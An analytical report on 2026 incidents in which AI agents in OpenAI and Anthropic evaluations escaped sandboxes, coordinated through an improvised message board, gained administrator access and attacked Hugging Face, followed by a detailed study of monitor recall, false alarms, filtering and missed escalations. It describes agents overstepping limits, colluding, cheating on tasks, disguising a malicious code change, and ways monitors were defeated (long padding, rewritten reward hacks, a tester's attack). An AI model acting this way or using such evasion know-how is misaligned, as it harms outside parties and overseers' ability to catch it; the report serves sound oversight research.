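OpenAI had a similar gap. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ran without three protections that the company provides for its released products. Customers' versions come with instructions that steer the model away from harmful actions and with classifiers that look for dangerous requests. OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they take effect. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations either,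 although they already covered many of its major RL training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents.

Some of these protections have to be off for a test to measure a model's underlying ability. OpenAI found that its product instructions and the software around the model could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Customers would want that, but it changes the behaviour under test. This is not a reason to turn off a monitor that reads the transcript and alerts a person, because such a monitor doesn't change the model's abilities and at most ends a run that has already gone out of bounds.

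The more likely explanation is that OpenAI had built its monitoring around a different risk. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its monitoring had historically concentrated on employees' coding use of its most advanced models and less on research workloads. This was a form of sampling by risk, because a coding agent works near a company's real code and credentials, while an evaluation runs in a sandbox meant to contain it. That choice was reasonable only as long as the sandbox contained the model.

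OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is evidence that the missing coverage mattered, but the monitors OpenAI had in early July would probably have done worse, because it has since used what it learned from the incident to improve their recall for this type of behaviour. Küsters also objects, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that being able to detect misbehaviour in one run is different from raising a usable alarm across millions of them.

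OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule covers any use with tools. Staff now have a simpler test they can apply in advance, instead of judging which workloads look dangerous. But the rule doesn't cover a weaker model, even one running on a badly configured network. Anthropic's January break-in involved an early version of a model that the company has since surpassed several times.

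### Evaluations on a contractor's systems

It is harder to establish who is responsible for monitoring when an outside firm runs the test. Typically, the model runs on the developer's servers and its commands take effect on the contractor's machines. The developer can read what the model wrote, while the contractor can see the network traffic and should know which connections are open. Each has part of the evidence and some reason to think that the other is better placed to watch.

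If both parties independently read a random 10% of the runs and recognise every incident they read, they would together miss a single-run incident 81% of the time. If each leaves the reading to the other, they will always miss it. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner Irregular about internet access, and said that neither of them knew about the fault until the July search. Each may also have relied on the other to read the transcripts. This is an inference, but it would explain how both organisations failed to notice real break-ins that they had records of.

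The fault affected more than one developer. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular of its incidents. Two days later, according to OpenAI, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website during a test. The site happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. The sequence suggests that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of OpenAI's incident, although Irregular was investigating separately and might have found it anyway.

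Meta confirmed a third case in August. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients had been affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That seems right for late discovery, because when several developers use the same contractor, one fault can put a model from each of them on the internet, and developers that trust the contractor's set-up will all have the same blind spot.

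A contractor or outside tester that monitors its tests can shorten the delay considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing models from OpenAI and another company on July 25. On July 28, before anyone had worked through the transcripts, it noticed unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. But OpenAI did not learn of its own model's part in the episode until August 3, six days after the Institute noticed the transfers.

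Both developers have since begun to set out more clearly who monitors outside tests. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the network is sealed, and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. The monitor must be told which systems are in scope so that it does not have to rely on the prompt's claims. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on monitoring, notification and conditions for stopping a test.

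Anthropic's rules cover cyber evaluations that partners run with their own software or sandboxes. When it published them, it was still preparing equivalent rules for other partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. A developer also can't tell whether a monitor is working just because it has assigned one to the contractor. To know which outside tests are monitored, it would need a list of all of them and regular confirmation, from the contractor's logs or its own, that each run had been read.

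## Automated monitors: missed cases and false alarms

A monitor can miss misbehaviour in a run it checks. It can also flag so many harmless runs that reviewers never get to the harmful one. Most changes that make a monitor catch more real cases also make it raise more false alarms.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

The usual monitor is an ordinary language model prompted with part of a transcript, a description of the behaviour to look for and a request for a judgement. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, quotes the list that the company's main offline monitors use. It covers serious departures from what the user wanted, deceiving the user, sabotaging the task, weakening security, and making agents harder to observe. It also covers anything that contributes to any of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out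 of the company. thezvi would add any behaviour that the monitor can't explain. That might catch misbehaviour nobody had thought to list, but reviewers would have more flags to judge.

Monitors differ in how much of a run they read. Anthropic's April risk update on Mythos Preview describes one monitor that reads only the model's latest output, including the chain of thought, and another that also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier steps. The output alone may not show whether an action, such as deleting a database, is sabotage or what the user asked for. Anthropic passes everything the first monitor flags to the second.

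A monitor can answer yes or no immediately, or write out its reasoning first. The developer can also get a score, either by asking the monitor for a number or by measuring the probability it assigns to "yes". The developer then sets a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it.

These judgements usually concern one action or one exchange, so the developer needs a rule for combining them into a judgement of the whole run. The simplest rule is to flag a run if any action in it crosses the threshold, but this produces too many false alarms on long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless run of *n* actions with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With *f* at 0.1%, this probability is 2% for a run of 20 actions and 85% for a run of 1,881, the length of the Mythos 5 run. A developer can require several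 flags instead, but then one brief harmful act in a long run may not trigger an alarm.

Another option is to have a model summarise the run. Anthropic developed a two-step version to look for misuse of its computer-use feature. A model first condenses each exchange into a structured summary, then combines those summaries into a description of the overall pattern. This can expose a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps. But each round of summarising discards detail, and a revealing remark can be lost if the model doesn't recognise its importance.

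### Recall, precision and rare cases

Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 real cases and 320 harmless runs has 80% recall and 20% precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags, and it can be tiny even when precision is very low.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four already known, which comprised seven runs. A monitor with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that read every transcript would have flagged all seven runs along with about 481,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in 69,000 would have been real. Anthropic's researchers review 50 transcripts a week from internal monitoring, and at that rate they would need 185 years to work through the flags.

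In general, if a share *p* of runs contain the behaviour, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When cases are very rare, precision is roughly p·r/f. For half the flags in the example to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in every 69 million harmless transcripts.

The same monitor can be very useful where misbehaviour is common. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents carried out safety research, training other models to behave better and testing the results. The company knew that such agents sometimes cheated, for instance by taking the test answers from a remote server or by reporting only their best results. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. If the true number was 40, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate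 would flag 36 of those and one or two honest runs, so about 96% of its flags would be correct.

The table applies the formula to three levels of rarity, assuming 90% recall. The middle row uses Anthropic's estimate that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated.

| Behaviour | Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
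|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in one run in 40 | 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Acts excused as simulated, in one episode in 4,000 | 2% | 18% | 69% |
| Break-ins, in seven runs out of 481 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A monitor that performs well in a study of cheating may therefore be useless for finding break-ins, even if it makes errors at the same rate. Precision was low in Anthropic's check of its contractor conversations, where none of the 62 flagged transcripts gave evidence of worrying misuse.

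### Moving the threshold

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real cases. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. They assume that the monitor scores a million runs, 100 of which contain real misbehaviour.

| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Weeks of review at 50 flags a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 1,002 |
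| Medium | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 102 |
| High | 50 | 200 | 20% | 5 |

The low threshold has the best recall but would produce the fewest discoveries in the first year. A team that judges 50 flags a week gets through 2,600 a year. If it took them in random order, it would find about 5 real cases with the low threshold, 41 with the medium one and, with the high one, all 50 of the real cases it flags. Working from the highest score down would find about 65, provided reviewers continued to the medium-scoring runs after finishing the top group.

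Changing how the monitor works can also catch more misbehaviour while giving reviewers more to check. Anthropic switched its prompt-reading monitor from a version that answered immediately to one that reasoned first. On 69 transcripts from a private test called Minimal-LinuxBench, in which Mythos Preview had succeeded at a secret side task, recall rose from 70% to 93%. But the share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, but the later stages of review had more than three times as much to sort through.

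### Screening in two stages

Developers can reduce the cost of monitoring by running a cheap filter over every transcript and passing only those it flags to a stronger, more expensive model. In Anthropic's wider search, filtering meant Claude read only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or under 2%.

Two stages also cut false alarms. If the filter wrongly passes 1% of harmless transcripts and the stronger reader wrongly flags 5% of those, only 0.05% of harmless transcripts reach a person. The reader can't recover real cases that the filter discards, so the detection rates multiply too. If the filter catches 90% of real cases and the reader flags 80% of those it receives, the system finds 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

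That calculation requires the reader's recall on the cases the filter passes to it. Developers often test each stage separately on the same set of cases, which leaves the combined recall uncertain. Suppose the filter catches 90 out of 100 cases and the reader, given all 100, catches 80. Together they find 80 if the reader would also have missed the 10 cases the filter misses, but 70 if the two miss entirely different cases.

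Anthropic's everyday internal monitoring also works in two stages. In April, its follow-up filters removed 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags. To test the filters, Anthropic hid five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to defeat the company's safeguards) in a day's traffic, and the system surfaced four. With such a small sample, that result is statistically compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

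Follow-up filters can drop real incidents that the monitor has flagged. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the relevant exchanges both times, but the incidents never reached a researcher. Anthropic thought this was probably because the filters emphasised routes to catastrophe, and it wanted the system to surface such clear violations of a user's wishes too. The same system did surface several of the model's most important dangerous actions, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.

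By August the filters were cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi's reading of the risk report. That would reduce the 481,000 false alarms in the earlier example to 2,600, which would take a year to review at 50 a week. But in two of the report's tests the filters also removed most of the real cases. thezvi argues that such losses are probably tolerable if they are random, but a real problem if they follow a pattern. The deleted jobs suggest that at least some do follow a pattern, because filters that favour one kind of harm will tend to discard others. They are likely to keep discarding the same kinds of incident.

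### What developers have measured

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful behaviour the monitor should catch. OpenAI's published alert counts show how often its monitor raised an alarm, but nobody can calculate recall (the share of real cases caught) from them without knowing how many real cases OpenAI's tens of millions of transcripts contained.

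Anthropic has published more detailed results, and the table gives some of its April figures for two versions of the prompt-reading monitor, one that answered immediately and one that reasoned first. MonitorBench is a collection of test transcripts for monitors. Anthropic ran the monitor three times on each of 20 hard examples.

| What the monitor read | Flagged when answering at once | Flagged when reasoning first |
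|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming transcripts | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure acts | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Hard MonitorBench transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| The best attack devised by a METR tester | about 0% | about 0% |

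The monitor's results range from complete success to complete failure, so a single recall figure would mean little without saying which test produced it. The monitor did best on the synthetic transcripts. The version that reasoned first did worse on the seven real ones, although with so few examples the difference could easily be chance.

Long transcripts reduced recall on MonitorBench considerably. When harmless text was added both before and after the misbehaviour, the version of the monitor that answered immediately missed almost everything. Anthropic considers padding on both sides less realistic than padding only the beginning, because the company runs the monitor many times within a transcript, so some readings come soon after the harmful act. Such readings are less likely if the monitor sees only a small sample of the exchanges. Length reduced recall less on a set of Anthropic's own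 examples, where the reasoning version flagged 87% after both 200,000 and 400,000 tokens of padding.

The METR tester spent three weeks trying to get past the monitors. The version of the monitor that answered immediately caught five of ten strategies devised by people most of the time, and Anthropic scored the reasoning version at 7.5 out of ten. The best strategy beat both almost every time. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover and use the monitors' weaknesses unless its prompt described them. That argument is reasonable for accidental or impulsive misbehaviour but weaker for a future model that has learned how the monitors work. Anthropic conceded that some of its protection depended on secrecy.

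The cheaper monitor, which reads only the latest output, flagged 96% of one set of whole conversations chosen for stealthiness, but only 72% of single synthetic outputs in which a model reasoned about high-stakes misbehaviour. In some of the missed outputs, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic said that some of these signals were still clear enough that it would like the monitor to catch them.

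Training monitors need a different measure of success because the same reward hack can occur in thousands of episodes, so the developer can discover it without flagging every instance. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, it caught about 90% of them often enough to rate each as a severe issue. In one of the missed hacks, a model used a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor classified this as inefficiency. In another, the model gave a wrong answer so confidently that an automatic grader accepted it. The monitor also passed a hack because the prompt described it as permissible. Anthropic sometimes includes such permission in training to stop a model from carrying the habit into other settings.

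Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still crossed the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 times, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic regards the test with repeated attempts as unrealistically harsh, since it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

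### Three known incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how several of its monitors would have responded to the break-ins it had disclosed in July. These were the Mythos 5 run, the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 on a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and a break-in by an unreleased research model. The test did not include the January incident.

| Monitor and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
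|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | flagged the run; no rate given |

The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Anthropic tested the classifiers from Claude Fable 5 (the general-release version of Mythos 5) and two other models. All of them would have stopped every run within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong, because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The figures in the table come from another test that used only the models' actions. Even in that test, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet.

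These classifiers therefore flagged all three incidents but would still have been little help in finding them. If they had flagged all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search, only six of the flagged runs, or about one in 23,500, would have been real break-ins. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in cyber evaluations for this reason.

Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, checks proposed actions before they take effect and denies dangerous ones, but the agent can then try something else. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have caught the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Auto mode would have denied only 7% of the actions in the research model's run, possibly because the run looked unusually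 like a normal exercise and auto mode is instructed not to block intended hacking practice.

The offline monitor's result was the most worrying, because Anthropic had designed that monitor partly to catch unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. The evidence had been in the monitor's original input, but the monitor classified the activity as allowed because the model mistakenly described it as a simulation.

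Hiding the chain of thought from the monitor would have exposed the Mythos 5 incident, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. It would probably have concealed the internal research model's run. The offline monitor caught that run, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor did not flag the user's messages, tool calls or tool results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone.

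A developer could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and review everything that either version flags. Based on these results, this would have caught all three incidents. It would also nearly double the amount of text the monitor has to process and could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

Giving the monitor less context may also help. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as evidence of a real system than the original had been during the run. The model could evidently interpret the clues, but it interpreted them differently when it was far into the task. A monitor that reads the entire history may be influenced in the same way.

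### What a flagged action says about a run

A 1% flag rate over a run of 1,881 actions amounts to about 19 flags. A system that alerted a person after any flag would have caught the run, but Anthropic judged that its own system probably would not have. A likely explanation is that 19 flags would not stand out in a run this long, because an earlier version of the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April. If the follow-up filters removed 95% of the flags, as they did with ordinary ones, only about one would remain.

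The difference between a 1% and a 50% flag rate matters more when the monitor reads only a sample of actions. In August, this monitor read 25% of potentially consequential tool calls in common coding set-ups but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools, according to ai.rud.is. At 0.2%, it would read about four of the 1,881 actions on average. The chance of at least one flag would be about 85% with a 50% flag rate and about 4% with a 1% flag rate.

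How much of an attack gets through also depends on what happens after a flag. The cyber classifiers can end a session after one flagged turn, so even a low detection rate per action could stop a long attack early. Auto mode denies individual actions and asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. If denials fell at random, three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate, and about once in 3,000 at the research model's rate of 7%. Denials probably cluster, which would trigger the question sooner, but at 7% most of the attack could still go ahead before the user was asked.

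The share of actions a monitor flags doesn't show whether it would have shortened the discovery delay. A low rate may be harmless if the flagged actions include the decisive one, and a monitor with a high rate may flag every routine step but miss the upload of malicious software. To judge the effect on delay, a developer needs to know when the first flag would have reached a person and whether that person would have seen enough to understand it.

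In April, Anthropic made a more optimistic argument, based on models having many opportunities to misbehave. A model that misbehaves with the same small probability each time can't reliably do so exactly once. Even at the probability that makes exactly one attempt most likely, it has about a 63% chance of making none or more than one. Repeated attempts give the monitor more chances to catch the model. With 70% recall, it would catch at least one of two attempts 91% of the time if its errors were independent.

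But that 63% includes the cases in which the model never misbehaves. Among models that misbehave at that probability, 58% would do so only once, and the share is higher for rarer behaviour. Three of the four incidents consisted of a single run, which fits this concern. When attempts are repeated, they may share the feature that made the monitor miss the first one.

### Recall on cases that nobody has found

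A developer can measure recall only on cases it knows about, and these are likely to be easier to detect than the rest. Suppose that of 100 real cases, 60 are blatant and 40 are subtle. The monitor flags 90% of the blatant cases and 20% of the subtle ones, so its true recall is 62%. If people have independently discovered 80% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, the known set contains 48 blatant cases and 4 subtle ones. The monitor's measured recall on that set is about 85%.

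The bias is worse if the monitor found the test cases, because it then tends to score well on cases it has already caught. Anthropic partly avoided this in April, because people or other systems had often noticed the dangerous actions in its test set independently of the monitor. But people and other systems are still more likely to notice acts with visible consequences, such as deleting jobs, than a quiet search for passwords.

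A monitor built in response to one incident may miss the next. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the three incidents that prompted them. That result is weaker evidence that they would catch a future incident, which may involve a different excuse or no attempt to escape a sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged a similar gap in its pre-release testing, which had never included a cyber exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

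Developers can use synthetic attacks to test for misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet. These attacks can be harder to catch than real cases, as METR's best strategy was, but someone has to imagine them first. A test set of models that announce a plan to sabotage their employer would not have revealed the weakness that Mythos 5 exposed, because Mythos 5 wrote that it was taking part in a harmless exercise.

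The least biased way to estimate how many cases a monitor misses is for people to read a random sample of the runs it did not flag. This is practical when misbehaviour is common. In the cheating study, a researcher could read a random 400 of the roughly 1,560 unflagged transcripts. If none contained cheating, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 12 missed cases, with 95% confidence. Assuming all 39 flags were correct, the monitor's recall would then be at least 76%. Anthropic said it was cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

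Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts is an impractical way to find rare break-ins. If the search of 481 million transcripts had missed another seven runs as serious as those it found, people would have to read about 167 million unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

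## Warnings that were seen and not acted on

When a monitor flags a harmful run, the flag has to reach a person (detection), that person has to understand what it means (recognition), and somebody with the authority to stop the run has to hear about it (escalation). Reading more transcripts improves detection but not recognition or escalation.

Suppose a developer detects half of its serious incidents, its staff recognise 40% of those as serious, and half of the recognised ones reach someone who can stop the run. One serious incident in ten then leads to a stop. With enough monitoring to detect every incident, the share would rise only to one in five.

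Most of the delay in OpenAI's best-known case came after detection. Its agents posted the first note on an improvised message board on May 12, 2026, and an internal team saw an agent using the board around May 26. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, 69 days after the first note and about 55 days after the first known sighting.

### The Hugging Face timeline

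The board developed on Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers so that agents could install software packages without using the internet. Many agents shared one login for it. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

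In late June and July, the agents that broke into Artifactory were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and use security flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

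| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote the first known stray file to Artifactory | No known response |
| May 12–13 | Began leaving and answering notes | No known response |
| May 26 | Used Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of disallowed internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | No known response that day |
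| June 27 | Probed the research network for open connections | A security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and closed the known routes |
| July 7–8 | Regained internet access and built a new board | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 |
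| July 10 | Found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
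| July 20 | | OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) checks part of this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They confirmed that the main July board began on July 8 and the attack on July 11. About 1,200 agents used that board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover the May events or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the record of who saw what relies on OpenAI's own account.

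### The chances OpenAI missed

The team that saw the board in late May had the most time to act, about 46 days before the attack began. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained how the team interpreted the activity. OpenAI let some research runs use the internet and gave some agents a tool for talking to each other, so either behaviour could have looked normal to someone who did not check that run's settings. In August, OpenAI wrote that the internet access was disallowed, but the team may not have known this in May.

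The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim, that one team saw some of the resulting internet access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that staff who saw the board decided not to interfere and not to tell their superiors. The leaders who needed the information in July certainly did not have it. But OpenAI's report doesn't record any decision in May, and the team may have noted the behaviour without considering whether to act on it.

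A rule requiring staff to report any unauthorised internet access to a named person within a day could have changed the outcome in May. The team would not have needed to judge how dangerous the behaviour was, though someone would still have had to check whether the run was allowed online.

The responders on June 27 knew more because they had traced the probing to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the responders let the evaluation continue. A likely reason is that they took the probing to be part of the evaluation, since ExploitGym asks models to hack. That would not explain why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages, or why they were probing OpenAI's network when their assigned targets were elsewhere.

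The responders also seem to have missed the most serious part, which was that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the previous evening and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports that it first found evidence of this kind on July 5. To find it earlier, the responders would have had to inspect Artifactory or bring in someone who knew how the agents were supposed to behave. Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the later attack, because agents in other runs had been using Artifactory in the same way since May.

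By July 5 the security staff had recognised a serious break-in. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

This was a quick and competent response to a software flaw. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents found others. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

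Fortune (2026) gave a different account on August 6, reporting that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI says in its later blog post that rebuilding Artifactory cleared the board as a side effect. The difference matters because restarting the evaluations would have been a much worse decision if OpenAI had full knowledge of the board. Both accounts may be partly true, since OpenAI's statement covers only what its leaders knew, and some of the staff who repaired the service may have known more.

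To act differently, the leaders needed to know about the board. Somebody from the May team or the June 27 response could have told them, or they could have worked it out for themselves. Mowshowitz points out that nobody seems to have asked how so many separate agents had learned the same exploit. The natural answer was that the agents were telling each other.

OpenAI's timeline contains no alert about the agents between July 8 and July 19, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. This part of the delay was a failure of detection. When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, OpenAI treated itself as a possible victim. To suspect its own agents, someone would have had to connect the announcement with the events of early July, which the company thought it had dealt with.

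The alert on July 19 concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. That attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

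If OpenAI's agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably still have learned of the attack, but from Hugging Face, which had the server name and could have traced it to OpenAI. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed.

### Looking for intruders and looking for misbehaviour

A company's security staff look mainly for intruders. If they trace an alert to one of the company's own evaluations, the matter can seem closed because nobody has broken in. Alignment staff, who study whether models do what their developers intend, would be more interested in why agents that should have been working separately were cooperating. But a port scan alert goes to the security team, and alignment staff may never hear of it.

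OpenAI reports that the reverse happened with its agents' edits to the German programmers' wiki. In one case a security explanation seems to have hidden a problem with the models' behaviour, and in the other a behavioural explanation hid a possible security problem. Both explanations were partly correct, which made it easier to stop investigating.

OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 without the people in charge knowing what other staff had seen. A meeting between the two groups would help only if someone had a duty to call it. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. Given what happened on July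 7, the rule on restarting may matter as much as the rule on stopping.

OpenAI describes the new triggers as severity-based, so whether they would have flagged the board in late May depends on how OpenAI measures severity. The board had done no visible damage by then, and a scale based on damage would have ranked it low. Mowshowitz thinks the underlying mistake was that staff judged the warning by its consequences, when it mattered because something supposedly impossible had happened. OpenAI's examples of triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both describe behaviour, so the board would have qualified before it caused any harm.

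Automated readers can also fail to recognise a warning. METR had too much text to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make the malice and deception clear. When METR had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that better prompts helped somewhat. The model had read the relevant passage each time, so having it read more text would not have corrected the error.

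### Dismissing correct flags

Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged faulty RL environments, but human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives. As a result, those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. The spring backlog and ambiguous cases are two possible causes. OpenAI notes that developers often want a model to find efficient shortcuts, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins. A reviewer with little time and an ambiguous case will probably let the environment through, because rejecting it makes more work for someone and the harm from keeping it is uncertain.

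Low precision can produce the same result through alert fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop responding. The problem is well known among security teams and in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound constantly and most alarms need no action. Even diligent, careful people can develop it, because they have learned that the alarm is usually wrong and they have other work to do.

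Dismissing an alert can be rational. Suppose stopping an evaluation costs $100,000 and letting a real break-in continue costs $20 million. A responder who weighs only those costs should stop the run whenever the chance of a real break-in exceeds 0.5%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that the next alert is real, adds one to the number of real alerts so far and divides by the total number of alerts plus two. If the responder has seen 200 alerts, all false, the estimate is 1/202, slightly under 0.5%, so the responder lets the run continue.

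This reasoning wrongly treats all alerts alike. If only two of the 200 had involved agents communicating across separate runs, the same rule would give a one-in-four chance that the next alert of that kind was real. That estimate is crude because it rests on two alerts, but it is far above the threshold for stopping. A responder who has dismissed hundreds of routine alerts may not notice that the next one is of a different kind.

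Wrong dismissals also distort the records a developer uses to judge its monitors. Suppose 20 of every 100 flags are correct, but reviewers wrongly dismiss 10 of them. The monitor's recorded precision will be 10% instead of 20%, which gives reviewers a reason to trust it less. If engineers tune the monitor to agree with the reviewers, it will stop raising some of the correct flags. Reviewers rarely learn of these mistakes, because a wrongly cleared run usually ends like any other.

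Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation for what happened at both companies, but neither has published the history of alerts its reviewers had seen, so it remains unconfirmed. It fits OpenAI's June 27 alert less well than Anthropic's dismissed flags. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert and correctly traced its source, whereas fatigued responders might not have looked at all. Their error seems to have come later, when they judged what the activity meant.

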